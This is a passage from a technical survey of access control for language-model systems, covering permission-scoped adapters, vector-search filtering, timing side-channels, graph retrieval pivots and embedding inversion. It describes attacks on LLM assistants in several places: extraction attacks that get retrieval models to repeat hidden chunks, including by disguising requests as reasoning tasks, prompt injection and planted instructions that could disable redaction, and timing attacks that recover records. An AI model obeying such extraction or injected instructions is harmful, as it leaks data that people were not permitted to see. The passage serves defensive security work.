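Retrieved evidence has to fit in the prompt. In the GPT-3 tests, the 4,096-token limit left room for at most 24 passages. Current models accept far longer prompts, but Tiwari and colleagues give other reasons to train on restricted data. They argue that fine-tuning is better than retrieval for learning a writing style or a specialised vocabulary, and for absorbing a large body of text. Their main example is a coding assistant for a company whose engineers can each see only some of its code repositories.

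They divide the training data into security domains, each with its own access permission. In the company's case, the handbook, the project plan and the salary review would each be a domain. They start with a public model, freeze its weights, and train a small add-on, called an expert, on each domain's data. When Ben asks a question, the software can run the handbook and project experts but not the salary expert. The salary review influenced only the salary expert's weights, so it can't affect his answer through the other two.

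The software must also choose experts without using hidden data. Many large models already contain experts, and a component called a router, trained on all the training data, chooses which ones to use. In an ordinary model like this, the salary data would affect the router, so Ben's answers could change even if the salary expert never ran. Records of the router's choices may be sensitive too. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) studies how such records can reveal which documents a model was fine-tuned on.

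Tiwari and colleagues replace the learned router with three alternatives. One asks the user to name the relevant domain. If the user has access to that domain, it picks the permitted experts that did best on sample text from it; otherwise it stops. Another compares the user's text with a summary embedding of each permitted domain and picks the closest matches.

The third method is meant for very large numbers of domains. It sorts similar domains into clusters in advance and searches only the cluster nearest to the user's text. To keep hidden domains from affecting the choice, the software calculates each cluster's centre from permitted domains alone, but it forms the clusters from all domains. A change to a hidden repository could therefore move two permitted repositories into different clusters and change which experts answer. The leak is probably small, but it violates the paper's definition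 of noninterference. The second method avoids the problem and takes about 0.16 seconds to compare 10,000 domains, so few companies would need the third.

Tiwari and colleagues tested the design with two language models, GPT-2 on 50 Reddit forums and OPT on 79 code repositories, treating each forum or repository as a domain. On the Reddit data, perplexity was on average 11.5% lower than the public model's when a user had access to one domain, and about 38% lower with access to all 50. It was 48% lower for a model fine-tuned on all the data without protection. On code, full access reduced perplexity by 44% to 62%, depending on the programming language, compared with about 75% for the unprotected model.

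The design added at most 1.9% to the response time and 13% to the memory used on each graphics processor, not counting the main overhead of running three experts at once on three processors. Merging the three experts' weights into one set avoids that overhead, but it reduced the best improvement on Reddit from 38% to 29%.

The paper reports no attempts to extract hidden data. This matters less for the first two selection methods, because their protection follows from how the system is built. Testing could still help find mistakes in the code.

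### Adapters for overlapping permissions

Most later designs use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A, so the model uses W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a typical adapter has about 65,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. A company can store many adapters and switch between them for each request.

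Chloe's case is harder than Ben's because her answers should draw on several domains at once. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, tried three approaches on two models with seven to eight billion parameters. Running one adapter per domain and averaging their effects took little compute, but performance collapsed beyond two domains because the adapters interfered with each other. Merging the adapters' weights in advance worked better with more domains but still lost accuracy. Training a new adapter on each combination of domains worked best, but *n* domains can require up to 2ⁿ adapters. The three employees need four, since everyone has the handbook and may also have the plan, the review or both.

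The difference was large even with two domains. Jayaraman and colleagues measured how much exact-answer accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, fell when they replaced the permitted adapters with ones for other domains. A bigger drop means that the permitted adapters contributed more knowledge. For Llama 3.1, the drop was 0.59 with an adapter trained on the combination of domains, 0.20 with averaging and 0.18 with merging.

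They also adapted membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. An auditor uses text from one domain and checks whether the model responds differently when that domain's adapter is active. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. With one active domain, the scores on four of the five datasets were between 0.93 and 1.00. Most attacks scored lower on the fifth, whose domains were artificial divisions of similar medical questions.

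A high score shows that the permission switch changes the model's behaviour, but it doesn't measure how much a determined user could extract without permission. The evidence against extraction comes from the design, in which no active adapter was trained on forbidden data. Jayaraman and colleagues also tested a version that tried to enforce permissions through prompt instructions, and found it ineffective.

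*AC-LoRA* (Lazier et al., 2025) avoids training an adapter for every combination. It selects adapters by permission and by similarity to the query, then merges their responses using the similarity scores. On two datasets, it matched or beat other methods of mixing adapters.

A permission switch can fail without any visible sign in the answers, so Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, checked directly whether forbidden parts of a model ran. They added 32 private experts to a version of the open model Qwen3 and froze its original weights. Before the router chooses experts, their software sets the score of every forbidden expert to minus infinity so that the router cannot select it. Permissions come from the surrounding system, never from the prompt, and the software denies access if the permission data is missing or malformed. It also labels the model's cached calculations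 by permission and does not reuse them under different permissions.

In 96 test events where the system should have denied access, no private expert ran. Huang and Singh then put an ordinary LoRA adapter behind a similar switch. The adapter was still called 1,225 times when access was denied. This was only 0.04% of the number of calls when access was allowed, but it was enough to break a guarantee that the adapter never runs when access is denied. Developers of adapter systems should therefore log which components run, as well as checking the answers.

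The private experts raised the success rate from 50.7% to 72.0% on one test of tool use and from 56% to 61% on another, but on a third the rate fell from 15.0% to 14.4%. The system has only one private group of experts, so it can't represent Ana and Ben's different permissions without further work.

### Designs that only reduce leakage

Some systems described as access control let restricted data affect everyone's model and then try to limit the effect. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) trains a model from scratch with a removable module for each restricted subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Text on that subject always updates its module, but in the main experiment it also updated the shared weights about half the time, so removing the module can't remove everything the model learned from the text.

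They measure the knowledge left after removal by how much ordinary training a model would need to perform equally well. In a test on children's stories, the model scored 0.61 on a topic whose module they had removed, where 1 means as good as a model trained on everything. A model that had never seen the topic scored 0.65, so removal worked about as well as leaving the data out. The method worked in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and one training run replaced five. It also removed knowledge far better than filtering did when some of the training data had no labels, a case in which the noninterference proof gives no guarantee. These results are good for limiting a broad skill but less reassuring for the salary review, because an average over many texts can't show that the shared weights hold no individual salary.

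Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, train one adapter on the original documents and another on a version with personal details masked or otherwise protected. A secret key at the start of the prompt selects the first adapter, and anyone without a valid key gets the second. The selector reads only the key's position, where the model's processing can't depend on later words, so a prompt injection after the key can't change the choice. In their evaluation, the selector always picked the right adapter and added less than 4% to the response time.

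The weakness of this design is that people without a key still receive an adapter that has learned from the restricted documents, including any name the masking software missed and everything it was never meant to mask. For example, a masked project plan might hide the engineers' names but still reveal the product. The design suits documents that everyone may read once the personal details have been removed.

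*DOMBA* (2025) combines two models, each trained on documents with many different access levels, using an average that stays close to the lower of their two probabilities. Suppose one model has learned a secret and gives its next word a probability of 0.9, while the other gives it 0.001. An ordinary average is about 0.45, but the harmonic mean, one of the averages the method can use, is about 0.002, so the combined model is unlikely to produce the secret unless both models learned it. This limits exposure without a separate model for every group, but users who are authorised to see the secret also lose access to it.

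### Choosing a design and revoking access

How often permissions change matters as much as accuracy. The table compares what happens in each design when Ben loses access to the project plan and when the company withdraws it from everyone.

| Design | Ben loses access | Company withdraws the plan | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | No change needed | No change needed | Work that needs no company data |
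| Shared model with differential privacy | Cannot exclude Ben alone | Retrain without the plan | General patterns across many people's data |
| One model per group | Replace the models for groups that include Ben and used the plan | Replace every model trained on it | A few groups that rarely change |
| Retrieval | Change the reader list | Delete the chunks | Documents and permissions that change often |
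| One expert or adapter per domain | Change Ben's permissions | Delete the expert | Large, stable collections such as code |
| One adapter per combination | Switch Ben to another adapter | Replace every adapter trained on it | A few common combinations of domains |

Experts look almost as flexible as retrieval here only because the whole plan is one domain. If the company restricts a single page of the plan to Chloe, it has to switch the project expert off for Ben until it has trained a new one without that page, because the current expert has already learned from it. With retrieval, the company would only need to relabel a few chunks. Shaaban and Elmahallawy's keys have a similar problem when one person's access changes. Issuing a new key doesn't require retraining the adapters, but if Ben and Chloe share a key, revoking Ben's access means giving Chloe a new one.

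Retrieval is the better default for most company documents, because permissions change often and the available tests show little or no loss of quality. Experts make more sense for a company with millions of lines of code in repositories whose membership is fairly stable. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) notes that developers who use experts have to distribute the additional weights securely, and that combining adapters for each request complicates the serving software.

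A company can use an expert for its coding style and retrieval for current documents. The noninterference proof still applies if the software selects the chunks and the experts for the same group U. If it checked both Ana's and Ben's permissions when choosing chunks for their chat but only Ana's when choosing experts, Ben could see an answer that draws on the salary expert.

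## Enforcing permissions before, during and after vector search

The noninterference proof requires that the model receive only chunks the user may read, and that the retrieval software choose those chunks as if the others did not exist. A company can check permissions at six points between the database and the user, but by the later points some part of the system has already used the restricted text.

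| Checkpoint | What has already happened to restricted chunks | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Separate indexes | Nothing, because the search never opens their index | Text behind a stolen password |
| Filter before search | The database has read their labels but has not compared their embeddings with the question | Small differences in response time |
| Filter built into the index | The search may have passed through their embeddings on the way to permitted ones | Response time, and which permitted chunks the search finds |
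| Filter on results | The search has ranked them against the question | How many of them matched |
| Redaction before generation | A redaction model has read them | Whatever that model fails to remove |
| Check on the answer | The answering model has read them and written from them | Paraphrases, hints and conclusions |

Banerjee and colleagues propose enforcing restrictions early in the pipeline. This would cover the first four checks, since each acts before restricted text reaches a model, but these four checks are not equally strong.

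### What a short result reveals

Suppose an assistant retrieves five chunks for each question, and Ben asks what the project spends on staff. The database searches everything and returns the five closest chunks, two from the project plan and three from the salary review. A filter then removes the three salary review chunks, which Ben may not read, so the model receives only the two from the project plan and answers from those.

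If the salary review had never existed, the same search would have returned five chunks that Ben may read, and the model would have answered from all five. Ben may read the same documents in both cases but gets different answers, which violates noninterference. If the assistant lists its sources and Ben sees two instead of five, he can infer that three hidden chunks matched his question better than the third-best chunk he may read. He could then ask about redundancies or a particular colleague, and work out from the missing sources what the hidden documents discuss.

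In the notation of the previous section, where D is the whole dataset, D_U is the part that the group U may read and x is the query, the late filter computes

filter_U(top_k(x, D)),

while a filter before the search computes

top_k(x, D_U).

The first expression depends on every document in the company, while the second depends only on the query and the permitted documents, as the proof requires. The second also gives Ben a better answer, because he gets three more relevant chunks.

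One fix is to keep fetching results until the system has five permitted ones. With an exact search, this returns the same chunks as an early filter would. But the search takes longer when it has to skip more hidden chunks, so Ben could learn from the response time what he previously learned from the count.

An early filter is still worth following with a late one, because in the *Bounded Provisional Visibility* tests the late filter caught newly hidden records that a filter inside the index often missed.

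### Row-level security

Many companies store their chunks in PostgreSQL, a relational database, and use the pgvector extension for similarity search. PostgreSQL's row-level security lets an administrator attach a permission rule to a table. The database then applies the rule to every query, even if a developer forgets to write a filter.

*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compares filtering in the database with filtering in application code after the search. The test used 50,000 documents divided among 20 tenants (customers or teams whose data must stay apart). Over 1,000 queries, filtering in application code leaked another tenant's documents 0.2% of the time, while filtering in the database never did. The database was also faster on queries limited by tenant and category, with a median of 0.46 milliseconds against 1.77.

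The 0.2% leakage rate represents only two queries, and both leaks came from simulated bugs in the application's filter, so the rate depends on which bugs Budigi and Sirigiri chose to simulate. Their example query also names the tenant and the reader in an ordinary search condition, which a developer could leave out. A true row-level security rule would remove that risk.

A more informative test would query for documents that the user is not allowed to see. *Securing the Agent* (2026) describes such a test, with three tenants and 300 probes for each configuration. For example, a finance user asks for engineering documents. The test compares systems with and without a permission gate, and counts a leak if a probe returns even one unauthorised chunk.

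Neither test would count Ben's short result as a leak, because no hidden text comes back. This matters especially for pgvector because, according to *Building An Integrated Vector Database System in PostgreSQL* (2026), PostgreSQL searches the vector index first and then evaluates the other conditions on the fetched rows. A condition that looks like part of the search can therefore act as a filter on results.

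Row-level security can run late even without vector search. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, explain why. PostgreSQL can force the permission rule to run before the user's conditions, but then it often has to read the whole table instead of using an index. To save time, it lets certain operators, such as "equals" and "less than", run first, on the grounds that they can't reveal a hidden value through something like an error message. The database finds the matching rows and then checks permission for each of them, so

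response time ≈ time to search + time to check permissions on the matches.

A query that matches only hidden rows and a query that matches nothing both return an empty result, but the first takes slightly longer.

Earlier researchers used this difference to test guesses one at a time. Espiritu and Cash showed that it can expose whole records if users are allowed to search by range. Each range query can rule out about half of the remaining values, so about 30 correct readings are enough to find a nine-digit identity number among a billion possibilities. An attacker can then combine several conditions in a query to learn which values belong to the same person.

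The test database held a million patient records, and the attacker was a doctor allowed to read only one clinic's patients. The permission rule looked up the doctor's clinic in a second table, and the lookup took long enough to measure. With each query repeated at most four times, the timing test was right more than 99.9% of the time, even when other users kept the server's processor 95% busy. A chain of 30 readings succeeds about 97% of the time at 99.9% accuracy per reading, but only 74% of the time at 99%.

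A simpler rule, which read the clinic from a session setting, was much harder to exploit. On a quiet server, one measurement gave the right answer 73% of the time and eight gave it 96% of the time. On a very busy server, eight measurements were right only 60% of the time. Encrypting the disk made no difference, because the database decrypts the data before searching it.

Espiritu and Cash found a related leak in Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, two text search engines that score documents using word statistics from the whole collection. A user could use those scores to recover words from hidden documents and, in some cases, roughly reconstruct passages. They conclude that filtering after the search is fundamentally flawed in any system that accepts flexible queries.

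Ben's chat assistant gives him less control. He can only type a question, and the time the model takes to write a reply would probably hide small differences in search time. An agent that could write its own database queries would bring him much closer to the doctor's position.

### Why approximate search is hard to filter

An early filter is simple if the search is exact. The database takes the chunks that Ben may read, compares each one with his question and keeps the closest five. This is slow in a large collection, so vector databases use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only part of the collection and sometimes misses a close match. Its recall is the share of the true closest matches that it finds.

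The most common method, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), links each embedding to some of its neighbours. A search starts at one embedding, follows links towards the question's embedding, and keeps a list of the best candidates so far. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) reports that this list typically holds five to ten times the number of results the user wants.

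Permissions interfere with this process. If the search avoids hidden embeddings altogether, it may have no path to some permitted ones, because the links to a passage in the project plan may run through the salary review. If it passes through hidden embeddings and discards them afterwards, it needs a longer list of candidates. Han and colleagues estimate how much longer with an inflation factor:

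λ = chunks in the index ÷ chunks in the index that the user may read, rounded up.

For example, if an index holds 10,000 chunks and Ben may read 500 of them, λ is 20. A search for five results would normally keep 25 to 50 candidates, but now it has to keep 500 to 1,000, so the main part of the search takes roughly 20 times as long. If the developer leaves the candidate list at its usual length, the search is faster but recall drops.

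This estimate assumes that hidden chunks are evenly spread, but often they aren't. Ben is asking about staff costs, so the salary review's chunks will be among the closest matches to his question, and even 1,000 candidates might include few that he is allowed to read.

Label-aware graphs are designed to keep permitted chunks reachable during a search. Han and colleagues describe two earlier designs. Filtered-DiskANN adds links based on labels, so that a search stays close to matching items. ACORN gives each item a longer list of neighbours, so that the permitted items still form a connected graph after the filter removes the rest. Both use extra storage for the links, and both treat a permission like any other filter, such as a product's colour or price.

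A shared graph can't fully satisfy noninterference, because hidden chunks influence which links the software creates. A new passage in the salary review could change the path of Ben's search and lead it to a different passage in the project plan. He would see only passages he is allowed to read, and the effect would be hard to exploit, but his answer would depend on a hidden document.

The difficulty doesn't arise when the set of permitted chunks is small. Han and colleagues found that comparing the question with every item in a small group is faster than using HNSW. If Ben may read only 500 chunks, the database can check all 500, which gives perfect recall and keeps chunks he may not read out of the ranking.

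### Trading storage for speed

Separate indexes give the strongest protection, but they duplicate shared documents. Suppose the handbook, the project plan and the salary review have 1,000 chunks each:

| Layout | Chunks stored | What Ben's search covers |
|---|---|---|
| One shared index | 3,000 | All 3,000, including 1,000 he may not read |
| One index per person | 7,000 | 2,000, all permitted |
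| One index per document | 3,000 | Two indexes of 1,000, all permitted |

One index per document seems to work well here because there are only three documents. It also works for group chats, since the software can search only the indexes that everyone in the chat may read. But a large company might have thousands of different reader lists, and each additional index adds a fixed overhead to every search that uses it.

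Two systems offer a compromise. Both organise permissions by role, such as accountant or engineer, instead of by person. *HONEYBEE* (2025) divides the collection into partitions under a storage limit. Its layouts range from a single shared index with filtered results to a separate index for each role. Finding the best division is too slow for large collections, so *HONEYBEE* uses a greedy algorithm to produce layouts for different storage limits.

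Han and colleagues start with smaller pieces, grouping chunks with exactly the same permitted roles into blocks. Their software can then copy a block into another index, which uses storage but adds nothing that the index's users may not read. It can also merge two blocks, which uses no extra storage but makes some users' searches cover chunks they may not read. The software makes whichever change saves the most search time for the storage it uses, until it reaches the storage limit.

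At query time, the system searches the fully permitted indexes first. Anything from a mixed index has to beat these results, and the system widens its search of a mixed index only when that could improve them. In tests on three datasets with several storage limits, the system was about 9 to 43 times as fast as *HONEYBEE* and 2 to 6 times as fast as SIEVE, which builds indexes for the filters that appeared most often in past queries. A variant was nearly as fast to search and much quicker to set up. On a million vectors, it cut the time needed to plan the partitions from 77–1,339 seconds to 2–4 seconds.

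These gains are largest for people like Ben, who can read only a limited part of the collection. A single shared index with a filter works better for someone like Chloe, who can read nearly everything, because few of the chunks searched are hidden from her.

With partitions, revoking access may require the software to move or delete copies of chunks as well as edit a reader list. Han and colleagues argue that this is still easier than removing a role's chunks from a shared graph, where the missing links can force a complete rebuild.

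Both systems are designed to make searches fast, not to hide the existence of restricted documents, so a merged index can still reveal something about them through its response time. A company could deal with this by forbidding merges that involve its most sensitive blocks, such as the salary review, and accepting extra storage or slower searches.

Data in a separate vector database can still leak if an attacker gains access to an account that can open it. In one test, *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) gave each tenant its own vector database and login details, then simulated 35 attacks on administrators' credentials. Two succeeded, though this is weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed at real companies.

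### Following links between documents

Some retrieval systems combine vector search with a knowledge graph, which records entities, such as people and projects, and the relationships between them. These systems first find a chunk by similarity, then follow links from its entities to related material. This helps with questions whose answers are spread over several documents.

It also creates a way around a filter on the vector search. Suppose Ben's question retrieves a passage from the project plan that names an engineer. The filter lets the passage through because Ben is allowed to read it. The graph links the engineer to an entry in the salary review, and the system adds that entry to Ben's prompt. This leak doesn't require an attack, because documents about the same people naturally share names.

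Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, calls this a retrieval pivot and shows that it causes leaks that vector search alone does not. The paper's proposed measures include the probability of a leak, the number of restricted items returned, the increase over vector search alone, and how far along the graph the leak occurs.

The defence is to check permissions each time the search follows a link. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, list Thornton's paper among access control defences for this reason. Checking only the final results would stop salary text from reaching Ben, but the search could still pass through the salary review to a document Ben is allowed to see. For example, the review might record that two engineers are being considered for the same promotion. If the system then retrieved both engineers' project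 assignments when Ben asked about one of them, he could infer that something connects them.

The links therefore need labels, just as the documents do. If the software found a relationship only in the salary review, the link should have the review's label, even if Ben is allowed to read about both people it connects. Descriptions the software generates about an entity need a joined label, like any other summary.

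Checks at every link are only as accurate as the labels. Suppose 5% of restricted items wrongly have an open label, and the errors are independent. A search that reaches 20 restricted items would then expose at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

With 10% of the labels wrong, the figure is 88%. A graph search can reach many items from one starting point, so a small error rate does more damage than it would in a search that returns five chunks.

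*Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that graph-based RAG systems may leak less of the original text but are much more vulnerable to the extraction of entities and their relationships. A test that checks only for copied sentences could miss most of the leaked entities and relationships.

### Filters that judge by meaning

Every check so far relies on a label that says who may read a chunk, but that label is sometimes missing or too broad. For instance, the project plan might contain one sentence about an engineer's pay, while its label lets Ben read the whole document. Some researchers have tried filters that judge the content itself.

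*CONTROLNET* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) checks queries using a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. For each role, the software records the activations that legitimate questions and documents produce. When a new query arrives with its retrieved passages, the software rejects it if the resulting activations are too far from that role's usual pattern. A small additional network can instead shift the activations back towards that pattern, which is meant to steer the model away from a harmful answer. Both interventions happen after the model has begun to process any restricted text that was retrieved.

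Yao and colleagues tested the method on a hospital dataset of more than 20,000 samples covering medical staff, accountants, logistics administrators and human resources managers. For detecting unauthorised access, the area under the ROC curve was about 0.91 with each of three models, meaning that a randomly chosen forbidden query was rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen permitted one about 91% of the time. But the software's decisions to accept or reject individual queries were correct only 67% to 72% of the time. Yao and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the subjects that different roles ask about. The gap between the two figures also suggests that the threshold for rejecting queries was poorly chosen.

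The method did much better against other threats, such as requests for the assistant's hidden instructions, where accuracy was at least 95%. Accuracy was above 99% for attempts to extract private data, but swapping five words for synonyms reduced the area under the curve by more than 0.1. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the method controls access by topic and can't filter individual words. It would have trouble separating Ben's legitimate questions about project costs from questions about his colleagues' pay.

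Redaction works on smaller pieces of text. *SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) lets a data owner write rules in plain language, such as an instruction to hide patients' names. During indexing, it attaches each rule to the chunks with the most similar embeddings. For each question, it retrieves the relevant chunks, ranks the rules attached to them and keeps the best matches. A language model then redacts the chunks under those rules, and a second model call answers the question from the redacted text.

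The redacting model is never given the user's question. This follows the paper's principle that a prompt must not contain both unfiltered data and unfiltered user input if its output goes directly to an untrusted person. A malicious question can still make the answering model repeat its entire prompt, but the data in that prompt has already been redacted.

Al Masoud and colleagues tested two forms of redaction on 20 short synthetic articles. One replaces sensitive words with placeholders and the other rephrases the passage. The comparison system put the rules, the original text and the user's question into a single prompt. The privacy score is the share of relevant rules that an answer obeys. The completeness score estimates how much of the safe information in a reference answer also appears in the system's answer.

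| Method | Privacy, normal questions | Privacy, malicious questions | Completeness, normal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Rephrasing | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Placeholders | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

Redacting first is clearly better than asking the answering model to keep secrets, but the best method still broke about a fifth of the relevant rules under attack. The true figure may be higher, because the test checked for particular words, such as a doctor's name, and would have missed a revealing paraphrase. However, the models had only seven and eight billion parameters, so a current model would probably redact more reliably. Redaction requires at least one more model call for each question, and the placeholder method was the slowest of the three.

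Some failures would remain even with a better model. Al Masoud and colleagues assume that nobody has planted instructions in the documents, since such instructions could turn off the redaction. They also give the example of a police database with a rule to hide the names of minor offenders. If someone asks what offence a named man committed, the system might reply that "a man" did not pay for parking, which reveals his offence because the person asking already knows his name.

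Like automatic classifiers, these filters should only add restrictions to the existing reader lists. A redaction rule could remove the one salary figure from the plan before Ben's assistant uses it, but at these error rates it would be reckless to use the same filter to decide whether he may see the salary review.

### How much a user can extract

Sometimes a company wants the model to read text that the user isn't allowed to read. For example, a publisher might sell answers based on its archive but not want customers to copy it. A permission filter can't help here, because the restricted text has to be in the prompt. Whether the text leaks then depends on what the model repeats and on any checks of the question and the answer.

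*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a user could extract this way. It tested six published attacks, each limited to 200 queries, against retrieval systems built on four document collections. The attacker could only send questions and read the replies. Each attack had to ask about enough different subjects to bring new chunks into the prompt, and then get the model to repeat them.

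The most successful attack, on a collection of Enron emails with the model Gemini 3 Flash, obtained 88.3% of the theoretical maximum, which is the number of chunks retrieved per query times the number of queries. If each query retrieved five chunks, the maximum would be 1,000 chunks, and the attacker would have obtained 883. This would be most of a store with 1,000 chunks but less than 0.1% of a store with a million.

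The results varied widely between models. The same attack obtained only 6.8% when the model was DeepSeek-V3, although a different attack obtained 64.4% from it. Zhang and colleagues found a simple pattern in these numbers:

share extracted ≈ share retrieved × share of queries in which the model repeats retrieved text.

One attack retrieved about 87% of the maximum number of Enron chunks with either Gemini 3 Flash or Qwen-3-235B. Gemini repeated retrieved text in 88.5% of the queries, and the attacker extracted 72.3% of the maximum. Qwen repeated it in only 0.5% of the queries, and the attacker extracted 0.5%. But another attack extracted 65.3% from Qwen. Across the models tested, better instruction following correlated moderately with more leakage (0.58).

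Leakage also depended on ordinary design choices. Rewriting the user's question before the search helped weak attacks by retrieving a wider range of chunks. Adding a summariser reduced leakage considerably but made the answers less faithful to the sources. Reordering the results made little difference.

Zhang and colleagues then added defences to a system using DeepSeek-V3 and a collection of financial texts. A model that screened incoming questions reduced extraction to below 1% for most attacks, because they openly asked for the text to be repeated. When the attackers disguised the request as an ordinary reasoning task, extraction rose to up to 59.6%. A second check blocked answers that overlapped too much with the retrieved text. With both checks, extraction was still 30% for the most successful attack.

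Checks for copied wording also miss secrets that are restated in different words. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports an experiment in which a filter blocked any answer that shared a run of eight words or word pieces with the source. The filter eliminated long verbatim copies, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. Applied to the salary review, such a filter would block a copied paragraph but allow a plain statement of what an engineer earns.

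Stricter checks make the assistant less useful. The same survey cites a system that kept only retrieved passages whose distance from the question was within a safe range. This reduced copying, but a score for overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.39 to 0.13. Another system screened questions successfully in English but leaked 7.5% of the time in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili.

The survey also somewhat supports early enforcement. Attackers who adapted to the defence recovered protected information in 38% of the studies that measured copied text, but in 4% of those that measured whether unauthorised documents were kept out. Weaker testing may explain some of the difference, because few of the studies included adaptive attacks.

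Slow extraction over many queries has received the least attention. Xu and colleagues found that only 2 of 56 papers on defences for retrieval systems dealt with harm that builds up over many queries. A simple measure is to limit how many different chunks each user can retrieve in a day. If the limit is 100, a user can extract the text of at most 100 chunks a day, however they word their questions, although several users could still pool what they collect.

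## What stored vectors reveal to someone who reads the database directly

A permission filter controls only what the database returns in response to a query. Someone who copies the database's files does not send a query, so the filter does not run. That person could be an administrator at the firm hosting the database, an intruder on the server, or anyone who has a backup.

If the database stores each chunk's text next to its embedding, the copy contains the salary review in plain text. Some companies avoid this by keeping the text on their own servers and sending the host only embeddings. The host returns the record numbers of the vectors closest to the query, and the company looks up the text. A thief at the host then gets embeddings instead of text, and perhaps the reader lists stored with them.

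A thief can learn from stored vectors without turning them back into text. If they can use the same embedding model, they can embed a phrase such as "redundancies in engineering" and check whether any stored vector is close to it. This works like Ben's search in the previous section, except that no filter limits the results.

### Turning a vector back into text

An embedding has more than enough bits to store the wording of a short passage. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, each token takes 15 bits, so a 32-token passage takes 480 bits. An embedding of 768 numbers at 32 bits each has 24,576 bits.

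Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that embeddings do retain most of this information. They treated inversion, the recovery of text from its embedding, as a search for the text *x* whose embedding is most similar to the stolen vector *e*:

x̂ = argmax_x cos(φ(x), e),

where φ is the embedding model and cos is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Different texts rarely share an embedding, so an exact match is almost certainly the original.

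Nobody can try every possible text, so Morris and colleagues trained one language model to guess the text and another to correct the guess. Their software embeds the guess, compares the result with the stolen vector, and passes the difference to the second model, which writes a better guess. In one example, the first guess named the right German painter but had the wrong birth date and birthplace, and the fourth guess was exactly right.

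Morris and colleagues tested a method for recovering text from its embedding. With an open embedding model, the method recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. With an OpenAI model of the time, it recovered 61% of 32-token passages but only 8% of passages averaging 81 tokens, although most of the individual words were still correct. From the first 32 tokens of clinical notes, it recovered 89% of patients' full names. They did not test passages longer than 128 tokens, and many retrieval systems use longer chunks.

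Newer commercial models have not solved the problem. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the same method to texts of 60 to 80 characters, with 800 texts in each category:

| Embedding model | Health-related instructions recovered exactly | General instructions recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base (open, 2021) | 14.8% | 11.1% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
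| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |

These figures probably understate the risk. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and followed one guess at a time. In 2023, following several guesses at once had raised exact recovery from 41% to 92% on the open model. Training the attack on the OpenAI model took about two and a half days on five GPUs, which many attackers could afford.

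However, health questions often share the same phrasing, which may have made them easier to recover. Elaasar and Lopes also did not separately measure how well names and numbers were recovered. A reconstructed salary review with one wrong digit in the salary would still count as close to the original, but a thief would get the wrong figure.

### When the thief doesn't know the embedding model

The 2023 method needs access to the embedding model and millions of example texts. Later work relaxed both requirements. *ALGEN* (2025) describes an attack that works with few leaked examples, whereas earlier attacks needed between 100,000 and 5 million. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents a method that recovers the main meaning of a text without training a separate attack for each embedding model, although the attacker must still be able to query the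 model.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed the need to know or query the model that produced the vectors. Their method relies on different embedding models arranging meanings in similar patterns, even though the numbers differ. They train a translator on two collections of vectors, one from the unknown model and one from a known model, with no text in common. They train it to produce vectors that resemble the known model's, keep the same distances from each other as the originals, and return to their original values when translated back. An attacker can then invert the translated vectors with an existing method.

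For the best pairs of models, another language model judged that the reconstructions revealed something about 80% of 50 Enron emails and 67% of tweets. The reconstructions were rough. For example, an email about an expense report awaiting approval became a garbled line about an upcoming "expense statement". Text this vague would not reveal a salary, but it could reveal that a company is planning redundancies.

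The translator also needs many vectors. With a million vectors from the unknown model, it matched 92% of test vectors to the right counterparts. With 50,000 it matched 81%, and with 10,000 only 1%. The company in the running example, with 3,000 chunks, would be safe from this attack.

It would be unwise to rely on keeping the embedding model secret, because most companies use one of a few popular models and a thief can try each in turn. The length of the vectors also narrows the choice, since the OpenAI model above produces 1,536 numbers and the Mistral model 1,024. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) showed that an outsider can sometimes identify the model by sending queries and comparing the returned documents with those each candidate model would return. Their method assumes the documents are public, so it wouldn't work directly on a private store.

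### What search still needs to see

A company could try to make the stored vectors useless to a thief, but this is difficult because a search has to compare them with the user's question.

| Protection | What the search software works with | What a stolen copy reveals without the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encryption, with decryption at search time | The original vectors, in memory | The number and size of the records |
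| Distance-preserving encryption | Altered vectors that keep roughly the same order of closeness | Which passages resemble each other |
| A secret transformation for each policy | Altered vectors, comparable only within a policy | Which passages share a policy, and which of those resemble each other |
| Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data | Encrypted vectors and an encrypted question | The number and size of the records |

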